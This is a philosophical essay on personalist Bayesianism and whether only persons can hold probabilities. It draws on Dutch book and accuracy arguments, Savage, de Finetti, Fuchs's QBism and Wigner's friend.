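# Who or what can hold a probability: personalist Bayesianism and the requirement of a person

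## What a personal probability is, and whose it is

Almost everyone who works with probability accepts the same few axioms, but people disagree about what the numbers measure. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) sorted the rival views into three families. On the objectivistic view, a probability describes something that repeats, such as tosses of a penny, and its value can be learned only by observing the repetitions. On the necessary view, it measures how far one set of statements logically supports another, whatever anyone thinks. On the personalistic view, which Savage held, it measures "the confidence that a particular individual has" in a statement, for instance that it will rain tomorrow, so two reasonable individuals with the same evidence may have different probabilities.

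Personalist Bayesianism is the claim that all probabilities are of this personal kind. Bayesianism is named after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century clergyman behind the rule for learning from data that appears below. On this view, a probability of 0.6 is always somebody's degree of belief, but the mathematics doesn't specify what that somebody must be. Fuchs (2019), in *Some Things We're Sure Of, Some Things We're Not*, asked whether a dog would do, or whether it had to be a person, or maybe a person with a PhD. Working statisticians can mostly ignore the question, since the believer is the statistician or the client. It is harder to ignore when someone credits an ant with probabilities, or speaks of the probability of an event in a universe with no one in it. *Holder* is the neutral word for whoever or whatever has a probability, without assuming what a holder must be.

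### The price of a ticket

Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. A person's probability for rain is the price in pounds she thinks fair for that ticket, meaning she would as soon sell it at that price as buy it. She must be equally willing to do either because a buyer would otherwise name a low price and a seller a high one, and neither price would show how likely she thinks rain is. If she buys the ticket at £0.60, she gains £0.40 if it rains and loses £0.60 if it doesn't. By calling that price fair, she treats the odds of rain as three to two, which is just enough for the possible gain to balance the possible loss.

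Savage preferred to speak of odds. In a 1959 London lecture, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* by Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), he defined the probability of an event A by the odds a person would barely be willing to offer on A against not-A, or p(A)/(1 − p(A)). This is the ticket price in another form. He told his audience to think of bets "rather small but worth considering", because a sensible person may change her odds when the stake is large enough that losing it would hurt. He also admitted that odds have the same defects as the price an owner would accept for a used car. She may have no exact figure in mind, and once she has a good offer, she finds it hard to say honestly what she would have settled for.

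Personal probabilities can be vague. In *Varieties of Bayesianism*, Weisberg could say only that the probability that it would snow in Toronto the next day, in February, was above 0.05 and no more than 0.5. Some theorists therefore allow a holder a range of values instead of a single number, though a single price is the usual simplification.

### Coherence and conditioning

Now the same person prices a second ticket, one that pays 1 if it does *not* rain. She thinks 0.55 is fair, perhaps because she priced the two tickets on different days without comparing them. Someone sells her both for 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.15 whatever the weather. If her prices had been too low, at 0.45 and 0.40, the other party could have bought both tickets from her for 0.85 and collected 1, and she would have lost the same amount. She can avoid a sure loss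 in both cases only if her two prices add up to 1.

A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the holder and together a loss whatever happens, is a *Dutch book*. (The argument assumes that someone who would take each ticket alone would also take the two together, which is reasonable when the stakes are small.) A holder whose prices leave no room for a Dutch book is *coherent*, and coherence comes down to one substantial rule:

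p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B), whenever A and B cannot both happen.

The addition rule comes with two conventions, that no probability is below 0 and that a sure thing has probability 1. Tickets again illustrate the reason for the rule. In a race with a single winner, a ticket on "red or blue wins" pays the same as a ticket on red and a ticket on blue together. Anyone who prices the single ticket differently from the pair is setting two prices for the same payoff.

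Coherence requires only that the rain bettor's two probabilities sum to 1, so she can move to 0.60 and 0.40, to 0.45 and 0.55, or to any other pair that does. Fuchs (2010), in *QBism, the Perimeter of Quantum Bayesianism*, compares probability theory to formal logic, which can show that a set of statements is inconsistent but not which statement to give up. The personalist's most distinctive claim follows from this: no standard outside the holder makes a single probability, taken by itself, right or wrong, and it can only fit or fail to fit with the holder's other probabilities.

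Describing how the bettor learns from data requires one more kind of ticket. Suppose her probability for rain is 0.60, and she thinks the barometer will fall with probability 0.8 if rain is coming and 0.3 if it is not. Her probability for "the barometer falls and it rains" is then 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, and for "the barometer falls and it stays dry" 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, so her probability that the barometer falls is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. Let q be her fair price for a ticket on rain that is refunded if the barometer does not fall. She could get the same payments by buying a ticket on "the barometer falls and it rains", which costs 0.48, and a ticket that pays q if the barometer does not fall, which costs 0.40q. So q = 0.48 + 0.40q, which gives q = 0.80. In general, the fair price of a ticket on A that is refunded if B does not happen is p(A and B)/p(B), the *conditional probability* of A given B.

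*Conditioning* is the policy of adopting that price as one's new probability when the data come in. For a hypothesis H and data D, Bayes's rule gives it as

new p(H) = p(H given D) = p(D given H) × p(H) / p(D).

The barometer falls, and her probability for rain rises from 0.60 to 0.80. A neighbour who trusts the barometer equally, but who had resolved the same conflict the other way, at 0.45 for rain, rises to about 0.69. Their probabilities are now closer but still differ. Savage thought that whatever objectivity science has comes from this convergence of opinions under evidence, though he warned that the convergence is uneven and that people who start far enough apart can still disagree after seeing strong evidence.

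A conditional price is different from a policy for updating, though the algebra can obscure this. Her figure of 0.80 given a falling barometer is part of her opinions today, while conditioning concerns what she will think tomorrow. A person could be coherent on each day even if her opinions changed erratically from one day to the next. Weisberg's survey accordingly treats the Dutch book argument for conditioning separately from the one for coherence. To condition, the holder must also last from one day to the next and in some sense stand by its earlier opinions.

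### Whom the founders had in mind

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti each had the idea of basing the whole theory of probability on degrees of belief. John Maynard Keynes had proposed in 1921 that probability was rational degree of belief, with "rational" meaning independent of anyone's preferences. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher, answered him in 1926 with openly subjective degrees of belief, and that de Finetti reached the same idea in Italy without knowing of Ramsey's work.

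In "Truth and Probability", Ramsey treated the believer as someone who acts on his opinions and can lose by them. If those opinions broke the rules of probability, he could have "a book made against him". *The Next Swan*, an essay on Ramsey's theory of belief, quotes this phrase and notes that Ramsey separated beliefs held consciously, in words or images, from mere habits of response, such as a chicken's avoidance of food it has found harmful. He thought the conscious beliefs were the ones to assess. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript to "Truth and Probability", he gave up the psychological reading of personal probability. He now read it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the worth of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On that later reading, what goes on inside the holder arguably matters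 less.

In his 1974 preface to *Theory of Probability*, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces with comments, de Finetti stated his thesis in capitals: "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST." He meant that it does not exist in the world outside us. He thought that people who believe in objective probability are projecting "our true probabilistic beliefs" onto the world, and he compared this to the old belief in witches. He wrote in the first and second person, and the person who holds the beliefs is "you", a reader who is unsure of the 2,001st digit of pi although it is "in principle, computable by you".

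Philosophers disagree about what de Finetti required of this "you". On the common reading, he defined degrees of belief by actual or hypothetical betting behaviour. Berkovitz (2017), in *On de Finetti's Instrumentalist Philosophy of Probability*, thinks that philosophers have largely misunderstood him. The dispute affects who or what can hold a probability. If betting behaviour defines belief, anything that bets has beliefs, but if bets only measure belief, the bettor must already have a belief for them to measure.

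Savage went further than either in describing the believer, and titled a section of his book "The person". In the London lecture, he told the statisticians that this idealized person never makes a mistake, never gives thirteen pence for a shilling (worth twelve) and never accepts a sure loss. "Though we are not quite like that person, we wish we were," he said. I. J. Good, another early Bayesian, had called the same figure "you", and Savage's name for it in the lecture was "thou".

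The wish matters because Savage offered his postulates both as an empirical theory and as norms. As a theory predicting how people or animals will choose, he thought them crude and often wrong. He cared about their use as norms, "to police my own decisions for consistency", and asked readers to judge a postulate by how they would react "if you noticed yourself violating them". His own example was a circle of preferences, in which he preferred f to g, g to h, and h to f. When someone pointed out such a circle to him, he felt uncomfortable, as he did when he found a contradiction among his beliefs. When he looked at the three preferences together, he found that he no longer held at least one of them.

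Elsewhere in the same book, Savage was less strict. He allowed that families, corporations and nations might count as "persons" in an extended sense, and that the theory might even fit them better than it fits people. He also allowed that animals continually make decisions under uncertainty, perhaps by mechanisms much like ours, though presumably without formal reasoning. He was blunt that no living person matches his idealized one, since weighing every possible plan against every possible state of the world is beyond human power even when planning a picnic. If holding a probability required being Savage's ideal person, nobody would hold one, so the requirement has to be something weaker, such as caring about falling short of that ideal.

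In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) doubted that the normative reading of Savage's postulates could be separated from the empirical one. Experiments had shown that people often violate the postulates, and many defenders replied that this didn't matter, because norms are meant to guide people who would otherwise break them. Shafer concluded that Savage's case for the norms relies heavily on assumptions about people that the experiments had refuted. If he is right, we need to know what the holders of probabilities are like before we can say what they ought to do.

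Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage all wrote about people, but their proofs work on prices or preferences and would hold for anything that had them. Their examples are therefore better evidence of what interested them than of what the theory requires.

### Belief, knowledge and information

The holder of a personal probability need not know the answer, or even much about the matter. Savage told his audience that anyone could find his own probabilities for the speed of neon light in beer by asking himself how he would bet, though no one would do it very precisely. De Finetti expressly rejected the idea that the holder is guessing some true probability behind the event, as Berkovitz points out in the paper version of his study. A bettor who says 0.60 is uncertain about whether it will rain, not estimating the real probability of rain.

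Being certain of a statement is not the same as knowing it. Someone who assigns it probability 1 would stake everything on it, and may still be wrong.

Personalists disagree about how ignorant the holder of a probability may be. The digits of pi follow from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner would have no uncertainty about them. De Finetti still let ordinary people have probabilities for them, because he held that what counts is "the extent of our own knowledge and ignorance". Savage's idealized person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that a calculation could settle. Harold Jeffreys, a Bayesian but not a personalist, similarly wrote that, on the data of pure mathematics, the statement that the 10,000th digit of e is a 5 is either certain or impossible. De Finetti's position suits all known holders of probabilities, since they have limited time and patience.

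A holder of a probability must have background beliefs. In Bayes's rule, the new probability of a hypothesis H depends on its prior probability, p(H), which the rule does not supply. Savage answered the slogan that data speak for themselves by saying that, when they do, they "tell us only how to modify our opinions ...". At the Second Berkeley Symposium on statistics, de Finetti described the main division in the field as between those who hoped to draw probabilistic conclusions from statistical data alone and those who thought this was impossible.

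Background belief enters the other factor too. Suppose 6 flies in a random sample of 100 have red eyes. If the true share of red-eyed flies is s, the probability of that result is proportional to s⁶(1 − s)⁹⁴, and everyone in the laboratory will probably agree on the formula. Savage held that the formula expressed a shared opinion about how someone had drawn the sample, and that agreement did not make it objective. He also noted that scientists who say they expect measurements to follow a bell curve start to talk of a faulty measurement when one reading lies far from the rest. Presumably they had doubts about the bell curve all along, so the probabilities a person states may not be the ones she has.

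A falling barometer carries information about rain in the sense that its needle and the weather tend to go together, even in an empty house. But for the needle to change anybody's probability, someone must take "the barometer has fallen" as given, and personalist theory does not explain how that happens. Fuchs argues that "agent" and "given a data value" are both primitive terms within probability theory. The theory guides agents on the basis of data, but does not explain where either comes from. This limit is defensible, since geometry does not have to explain where surveyors come from either. However, the theory therefore does not settle whether a barometer, or the person who taps it, is the sort of thing to which data are given.

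### Three questions that look like one

Arguments about who can hold a probability often go wrong because the people arguing are answering different questions. An automatic betting kiosk, for instance, might buy rain tickets at 0.60 and no-rain tickets at 0.55.

On a strictly behavioural definition of belief, the kiosk's prices might be enough for it to have degrees of belief. They are not enough if belief also requires some grasp of what rain is.

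A thing is *bound* by coherence only if its incoherence counts as its own fault. The kiosk will lose 0.15 on every pair of tickets, as the human bettor did, but the owner bears the loss, and it is natural to say that the owner or the programmer made the mistake. Being bound by coherence is also different from having beliefs, since a very young child or a dog may well expect things more or less strongly without our thinking it at fault when its expectations conflict.

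Probabilities are very likely useful for describing the kiosk, but for a personalist they belong to whoever gives the description. A rival bookmaker who wanted to predict the kiosk's prices might do well to model it as a gambler with odd opinions about the weather. The model's success would not show that the kiosk has opinions, since probabilities also describe a roulette wheel extremely well and no one concludes that the wheel expects anything.

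Savage read his postulates both as norms and as predictions of behavior, which already separates the second question, about whom the norms bind, from the third, about whose behavior the predictions fit. Showing that a creature's movements match a probabilistic model answers only the question about description. Evidence that a creature cannot feel bound by a norm does not, by itself, show that it has no degrees of belief.

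Accounts of probability differ on who or what can hold one. On one view, only a person can, because only a person can notice a conflict among her beliefs and fix it. QBism, the reading of quantum theory on which quantum states are an agent's personal probabilities, has its own account of agents and of the narrower class of agents who use the theory. Behavioural views attribute probabilities to any creature whose choices reveal expectations. Other views count a physical system as a holder if its inner states, under some rule that assigns a belief to each state, change as Bayes's rule prescribes. Some philosophers do without a holder and take a probability to be the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, or a feature of the world itself. Many of those who favour the evidence view also call themselves Bayesians. Fuchs and Stacey (2016) report in *QBism* that QBists stopped taking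 the B in their name to stand for "Bayesian" because the label covers so many positions.

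## The case that only a person can hold a probability

The argument that only a person can hold a probability starts from the need to resolve conflicts between probabilities. The bettor who priced rain at 0.60 and no rain at 0.55 stood to lose 0.15 whatever the weather. Coherence is a standard her prices should meet, but she can hold prices that fail it. She can work out from the rules of probability that the two prices conflict, but not which to change, so she has to choose on other grounds and answer for her choice. A person can do this, whereas ants and rocks cannot and dogs probably cannot. On this argument, they therefore have no probabilities of their own, even if probabilities are useful to someone studying them. A "person" here is whoever can find and fix such conflicts, and need not strictly be human.

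### A rule that people can break

Fuchs and Stacey explain the status of the Born rule, which physicists use to get probabilities from quantum states, by comparing Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, with the Ten Commandments. A field that violated Maxwell's equations would not be an electromagnetic field, whereas the commandment against stealing still applies to people who steal. QBists treat the Born rule as a further norm on top of coherence, but the comparison suits coherence just as well. If coherence were a law of nature, we could find the holders of probabilities by looking for things that behave coherently. But if it is more like a commandment, it applies to those who can break it and can see that they have.

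A dog told to sit only has to sit, but the bettor has to decide how to comply, because infinitely many pairs of numbers sum to 1. Fuchs and Stacey (2025), in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, imagine a physicist who has settled what to expect if he measures a particle's spin along each of three axes. By the Born rule, those expectations fix what he should expect along a fourth. If the fourth number seems absurd to him, he may change any of the first three, perhaps because his lab table is slightly crooked and he has more experience measuring along the fourth axis.

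In a passage from *Understanding Uncertainty* that Fuchs and Stacey quote, the statistician Dennis Lindley called the Bayesian outlook egocentric, a tale of "one person contemplating the world and not wishing to be stupid". By "stupid" he meant incoherent. His sentence describes whom the theory is for and doesn't prove that nobody else could qualify, but the argument relies heavily on the word "wishing". A person's beliefs come from her own history and experience, and if they clash, Fuchs and Stacey place the responsibility on her alone.

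### Whether a formula could do the mending

The step from "something must choose" to "a person must choose" is open to doubt. Suppose the bettor keeps her prices in a spreadsheet that divides each one by their total whenever the total is not 1. It turns 0.60 and 0.55 into about 0.522 and 0.478, which removes the conflict without anyone thinking about the weather. A different spreadsheet might subtract half the excess from each price, which gives 0.525 and 0.475, also a coherent pair. A personalist will answer that whoever wrote the formula chose the repair, and chose it badly if the bettor had good reason to trust one of her prices more than the other.

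Bayes's rule does not remove the need for a choice either. *You can only become coherent by ‘converting’ non-Bayesianly* (2014) argues that a believer with incoherent degrees of belief can never become coherent merely by conditioning, and has to "convert" instead. Suppose the barometer falls while the bettor still gives rain 0.60 and no rain 0.55. She still gives a fall a probability of 0.8 if it will rain and 0.3 if it won't, so she multiplies 0.8 by 0.60 to get 0.48, and 0.3 by 0.55 to get 0.165. If she had separately priced a falling barometer at 0.60, Bayes's rule gives her 0.80 for rain and 0.275 for no rain, and she is still incoherent. If she instead divides by the sum of 0.48 and 0.165, she gets about 0.744 and 0.256, which sum to 1. So "never" looks too strong, but the second calculation makes her coherent in the same way as the first spreadsheet did, through her choice of formula,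 which the barometer's fall did not determine.

A more ambitious reply is that there is always one correct repair. The physicist Markus Mueller, whom Fuchs and Stacey quote, holds that everything an agent has experienced and remembers should determine a single right assignment of probabilities. A machine could then in principle compute it, and nobody would need to choose. Fuchs and Stacey answer that no agent ever has such a complete stock of experience to compute from, and that even for one agent the assignment is not unique. They say people guess, readjust, and write something down because they have to decide. This describes people convincingly, but a machine with a small memory and a deadline is in much the same position. If there is a difference, it must lie in taking responsibility for the result.

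*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) best illustrates that difference. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 60 per cent of the days for which he announces a probability of 0.6, and likewise for his other probabilities. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns how each day turned out must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. His own beliefs therefore rule out a bad enough record. Dawid saw no difficulty for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people use it tentatively and will modify or discard it when it goes wrong. The human forecaster has to be just as suspicious of his own opinions and revise or replace them himself, by a process that Dawid conceded is "intrinsically incoherent".

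Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper in the same journal, was not persuaded that the forecaster needed to do this, because no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the infinitely long run. His objection does not remove the contrast between a program that others correct and a person who corrects himself, though that contrast would be weaker for a program that checked its own record and recalibrated itself.

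### Ants, dogs and the "normative struggle"

Fuchs worked out his view of animals in an argument he later described in an email. Someone had asked whether a user of quantum theory must be conscious. He disliked the question and answered that using quantum theory takes whatever using probability theory takes. He added, "Dogs don't collapse wave functions because dogs don't use wave functions." (A wave function is a quantum state, and for a QBist its "collapse" on measurement is a change in somebody's beliefs.) Someone immediately objected that ants already use probabilities, because one can model their paths with suitable probabilities and utilities. Fuchs replied that this proved nothing, because to use probability theory in his sense one must use it internally and as a norm, and ants surely don't. The response was "So you do require consciousness?", and his account ends there.

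Fuchs concluded from the exchange that models of agents from the outside leave out the "normative struggle", the effort of fitting one's past experience together into expectations one is prepared to act on. He is right that a good model of an ant's path does not show an ant consulting probabilities. But an outside model of a human shopper would leave out the shopper's struggles too, so their absence from a model is no evidence about whether the ant struggles. We know that people struggle from our own experience and from reports such as Savage's of his circular preferences. Fuchs supports his claim about ants only with the word "surely", though most people would probably agree with him.

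His remark about dogs concerns only wave functions, which most people don't use either and nobody used before the 1920s. He also wrote that the struggle is necessary for "any but the most trivial probability assignments", which leaves room for trivial ones without it. A dog's confidence that the sound of the lead means a walk might be one of these.

### An agent as a point in geometry

Fuchs calls "agent" a primitive term of probability theory. DeBrota and Stacey (2019), in *FAQBism*, compare it to "point" and "line" in David Hilbert's axioms for geometry, and to "number", "zero" and "successor" in Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic. A reader of Hilbert learns what points are from how the axioms relate them to lines, for instance that exactly one line passes through any two points, and not from a definition. DeBrota and Stacey hold that "gambler" and "expectation" likewise cannot be broken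 down into simpler terms within probability theory, and that "agent" gets its meaning from its use together with "experience".

A term of this kind can still exclude things. The days of the week are not numbers in Peano's sense, with "the next day" as successor, because Peano's zero comes after nothing and every day comes after another day. But anything that satisfies the axioms qualifies. Hilbert is supposed to have said that one should be able to put tables, chairs and beer mugs in place of points, lines and planes. By that standard, an agent is anything whose prices or preferences fit together in the right way, so the ant in the model is an agent and the rain bettor, with her 0.60 and 0.55, is not. That is plainly the wrong result. The comparison with geometry fails here because, unlike a point, which must satisfy the axioms to be a point, a person can be incoherent and still be a person.

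Fuchs excluded the ant by requiring internal, normative use, which is not among the axioms. He can add that requirement, but doing so begins to say what an agent is. He therefore has to justify the addition, and calling the term "agent" primitive doesn't justify it.

QBists do not insist that an agent be a person in the everyday sense. DeBrota and Stacey write that an agent need not be human, and that the quantum formalism leaves open how much the agent remembers, how much energy it consumes and how long it can sustain conscious thought. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold had asked how someone designing a nuclear waste store could have probabilities for decays centuries after the designer's death. DeBrota and Stacey answered that the agent making this bet may be a community, perhaps a scientific collaboration that gains and loses members over time. A collaboration seems to meet the requirement,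 because it can discover that two of its published figures conflict and argue about which to withdraw.

Critics outside QBism have wanted a tighter limit on who counts as an agent. *External observer reflections on QBism* (2015) argues that the class of agents "has to be constrained", and supports restricting it to agents who follow the Born rule because this excludes "Ivan" from the taiga. QBists have since defined agents and users separately. The Born-rule restriction doesn't help settle whether a dog can hold a probability, because it also excludes Ivan, who can certainly have a probability for rain.

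### People who never check

Infants do not check their beliefs for coherence, and adults seldom do. If holding a probability required checking for coherence, most people would hold hardly any. A defender of the argument will say that the ability to check is enough. Savage's test was how you would react if you noticed a violation, and most adults, shown the two rain tickets side by side, would see that something was wrong and change a price.

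This answer works for adults but not for a six-month-old, to whom nobody can show the tickets. The fact that the infant will acquire the ability later does not give it probabilities now, just as a child who will one day be able to sign contracts has not signed any yet. It seems better to accept that infants have expectations but do not yet have probabilities in the demanding sense. A difficulty is that an expectation of being fed may be just as strong the month before the child can reflect on it as the month after. Since the ability presumably grows by degrees, the line between the infant and the older child will be blurred, and perhaps also the line between the child and the dog.

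Coherence is also a weak requirement. Kadane pointed out that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent. A creature with few expectations might never find them in conflict, and we could not tell from this whether it would be able to resolve a conflict if it had one.

### Truths that nobody has worked out

A second difficulty is that no real person can be fully coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a version of the axioms for sentences in which every logical truth has probability 1. A coherent holder must therefore be certain of every logical truth, including those no one has proved. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*, and the same problem arises with arithmetic.

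Suppose someone offers the bettor a ticket that pays 1 if 1,517 is a prime number. She sees that the number is odd, tries dividing it by 3, 5 and 7 without success, and pays 0.70. But 1,517 is 37 × 41, so the ticket was worthless from the start, and anyone who knew this could sell it to her at a sure profit. She was incoherent by the strict standard, although she did nothing we would ordinarily call unreasonable. Savage raised this problem against his own theory in 1967. He pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

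People also fall short of the Bayesian ideal outside mathematics. Kadane observed that a forecaster with the complete set of beliefs that Dawid's theorem assumes would have to foresee every event that might ever influence his forecasts, including new theories of meteorology, and forget nothing. No human being can do that. Bayesians also disagree about how much of the ideal a person must accept to count as one of them. Jeffrey begins *Bayesianism with a Human Face* by calling himself a Bayesian, then lists definitions that exclude him, including Ian Hacking's.

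If people cannot meet the standard, it is hard to see how failing to meet it could separate dogs from us. In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability", also from 1967, Hacking had proposed requiring a person to be certain only of those logical truths that she knows to be logical truths. In betting terms, she must avoid any set of bets that loses in every case she still regards as possible. Before she has factored 1,517, she still regards it as possibly prime, so 0.70 for prime and 0.30 for not prime are acceptable prices. Once she multiplies 37 by 41, she can rule out that it is prime and must lower that price to 0, although she has received no outside information.

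This preserves the idea that ordinary people are subject to coherence, but it makes coherence demand more of a person the more logic she understands. A dog that recognises almost no logical relations would meet nearly all of its demands without trying. The defender of the person requirement then can't use coherence itself to exclude the dog, and has to point to the bettor's ability to find conflicts she hadn't known about, as she did with her multiplication. That ability may well be rare among animals.

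### Having beliefs and managing them

The argument shows, at most, that only persons can manage their degrees of belief. A dog waiting at the door may expect its owner, and expect her more strongly at six o'clock than at three, without ever reviewing the expectation. To conclude that only persons have degrees of belief, one needs the further premise that having a degree of belief includes being answerable for how it fits with the holder's other ones.

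Defenders can support this premise with Fuchs and Stacey's description of a probability assignment as a tool that an agent uses to make gambles and decisions. A tool needs a user, and on this account a person has to turn a bare expectation into a probability. The bettor's case gives this view some support, because she very likely had no figure of 0.60 in mind until someone asked her for a price, and she had to think to arrive at one.

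But she had already picked up an umbrella before anyone asked. Her expectation of rain was guiding her, and in that respect she was like the dog at the door. If she held no probability at that moment, then people hold very few probabilities, and only briefly, mostly when a bookmaker or statistician asks for one. But if she did hold one, she didn't need reflection to hold it, so the dog might hold one too. The defenders' reply seems right about the number she states but wrong about the expectation behind it. We need experiments on animals to find out whether dogs have expectations that vary in strength, because arguments about norms can't settle that.

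### Something to lose

A rock accepts no bets, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it. This does not make the rock coherent, because it has no betting prices that could agree or conflict. The Dutch book argument might suggest the simple explanation that coherence applies only to those who have something to lose.

But having something to lose is not enough. An ant can lose its life by taking a bad path, and over many generations natural selection tends to remove ants that waste food and effort. This changes the population without any ant having to notice or correct a mistake, much as the owners of Dawid's diagnostic program replace it with a better one.

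Caring about gains and losses does not seem necessary either. If the bettor were playing for matchsticks, or were so rich that she would not miss the money, she would still have priced the pair of tickets at more than it can ever pay. Most people with inconsistent opinions never meet a bookmaker who exploits them, but we still call their opinions inconsistent. The sure loss reveals a fault in the valuations themselves. On that reading, a holder needs valuations, which the rock lacks, but need not care much about gains and losses.

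### Accuracy without bets

The philosopher James Joyce took the money out altogether. In "A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism" (1998) he argued that incoherent beliefs are faulty because they are further from the truth than they need to be. Count the truth about a statement as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and measure the error of a belief by the square of its distance from that number. If it rains, the bettor's 0.60 for rain is off by 0.40 and her 0.55 for no rain is off by 0.55, so her total error is 0.16 + 0.3025 = 0.4625. The same sum for some coherent pairs gives these results:

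| Belief in rain, in no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.55 | 0.4625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.525, 0.475 | 0.4513 | 0.5513 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.3200 | 0.7200 |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 0.6050 | 0.4050 |

The pair 0.525 and 0.475 is closer to the truth than her own beliefs, whether or not it rains. A graph shows why, with belief in rain on the horizontal axis and belief in no rain on the vertical axis. The truth is the point (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it does not, and the coherent pairs lie on the line between these two points. Her beliefs lie off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.525, 0.475). By Pythagoras's theorem, that point is closer than hers to both ends. A point already on the line cannot move closer to one end without moving further from the other.

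So every incoherent pair has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever happens, and no coherent pair has such a rival. Like the Dutch book argument, this result does not determine what the bettor should believe instead. She could change her beliefs to 0.60 and 0.40, or to 0.45 and 0.55. Both pairs are coherent and the argument rules out neither, although each is less accurate than her original beliefs in one kind of weather.

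The result depends on how one measures error. If we add the distances without squaring them, her incoherent beliefs score 0.95 if it rains and 1.05 if it doesn't, and the coherent beliefs 0.525 and 0.475 score the same. Joyce therefore had to defend conditions on what counts as a reasonable measure of inaccuracy, and critics can challenge those conditions.

Without bets, the argument needs a holder for whom inaccuracy is a failure, but no longer one who trades or minds losing. A rock has no expectations. A barometer can be wrong, but its maker and owner, not the barometer, want it to be accurate. If aiming at accuracy means intending to be accurate, the holder must be able to think that her beliefs might be false, and perhaps only persons can. Yet people seldom form beliefs with that intention. Someone who glances out of the window and sees rain has not set herself a goal. Aiming might instead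 mean only that a creature's expectations serve to match what happens and change when they turn out wrong. Then a dog that gives up waiting at the door after an hour is also aiming at accuracy, and its expectations could be less accurate than they need be even if the dog never finds out.

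## Who counts as an agent in QBism

QBism can't leave the agent undefined as easily as other theories of personal probability can, because it holds that an experiment has no result until someone experiences one. A theory of bets on rain can leave the bettor undefined without raising any doubt about the weather, since tomorrow will be wet or dry whether or not anyone bets.

Physicists describe a particle by a quantum state, which they use to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. Textbooks give two rules for how the state changes. While nobody measures the particle, its state changes smoothly, by the Schrödinger equation. When somebody measures it, the state jumps to one that matches the result. The two rules give different answers, and physicists have no agreed definition of measurement that determines when each applies. Zwirn (2015), in *The Measurement Problem*,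 quotes the physicist John Bell, who mocked this gap by asking whether the world had to wait for a single-celled creature before its state could jump, or for "some better qualified system ... with a PhD".

QBists respond that the state is a set of somebody's personal probabilities, not a property of the particle, and that the jump is a change in that person's expectations. Fuchs and Stacey accept the consequence that there were no quantum states before there were people using quantum theory. QBists also hold that the result of a measurement is an experience of whoever makes it. They therefore need someone to hold the probabilities and someone to have the experience.

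### Wigner and his friend

The physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a closed laboratory who measures the spin of a particle, which can come out only "up" or "down". Suppose she thinks the two equally likely and then sees "up", which settles the question for her. Wigner, waiting outside, treats the whole laboratory, including his friend, as one quantum system. Its state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation and still includes both possibilities, so for him there is no result yet.

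The friend's "up" is her own experience. In *Respecting One's Fellow*, DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack (2020) conclude that a result is not a fact that anybody could check. If it were, Wigner and his friend couldn't both be right. Wigner's state concerns what he should expect if he opens the door and asks her what she saw, and her answer will be a result for him.

This solution requires both Wigner and his friend to be agents. If the friend were only laboratory equipment, her "up" would be nobody's experience and so would not be a result. If her result held for everyone, Wigner would have the wrong state, and there would be a correct one after all. DeBrota and colleagues therefore insist on complete symmetry. When Wigner acts on the laboratory, his friend also acts on him, even though she is the one inside it. They apply this symmetry to a newer puzzle by Veronika Baumann and Časlav Brukner, in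 which the friend also predicts the result of Wigner's measurement and the usual calculation seems to mislead her. DeBrota and colleagues think the calculation goes wrong because it does not treat her as an agent on the same footing as Wigner.

Wigner thought it absurd to describe a conscious friend in this way, since it seemed to leave her in "suspended animation" until he spoke to her. Fuchs and Stacey (2025) reply that he can assign his friend a quantum state and still call her a person. He may believe that she would pass for human in any conversation, feel for her, and expect to miss her if she left. These beliefs all belong in the state he assigns, because they affect what he expects of her.

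The reply removes the contradiction, but it makes "the friend is an agent" one of Wigner's beliefs, and he could believe the same of a convincing robot. A QBist can say that each user of the theory need only decide how to treat the others. That is enough for Wigner to place his bets, but it doesn't specify what has to be true of the friend for her to place her own.

### From knowledge to belief

QBists first described quantum states as states of knowledge, and only later as states of belief. In a version of the story that Fuchs and Asher Peres published in 2000, a colleague called Cathy makes a measurement involving a piece of cake, and they wrote that she just "acquired the knowledge" of what she could eat. Zwirn (2019), in *Is QBism a Possible Solution to the Conceptual Problems of Quantum Mechanics?*, calls the later change a move from an "epistemic" view to a "doxastic" one. Fuchs (2023),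 in *QBism, Where Next?*, dates his own change of mind to 2001 and recalls that Carlton Caves, David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack were all reluctant to go so far, and that Caves eventually left the project.

The wording matters because nobody can know something false. If the friend *knows* that a second measurement of the spin would give "up" again, there must already be a fact about what it would give. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that whenever we can predict a quantity with certainty, without disturbing the system, something real in the system corresponds to it. Many physicists conclude from this argument and a later theorem of Bell's that measuring one particle can affect another far away. QBists reject the inference from certainty to something real in the system. For them, certainty is only a belief held with probability 1, and nothing in the particle guarantees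 that the belief will come true.

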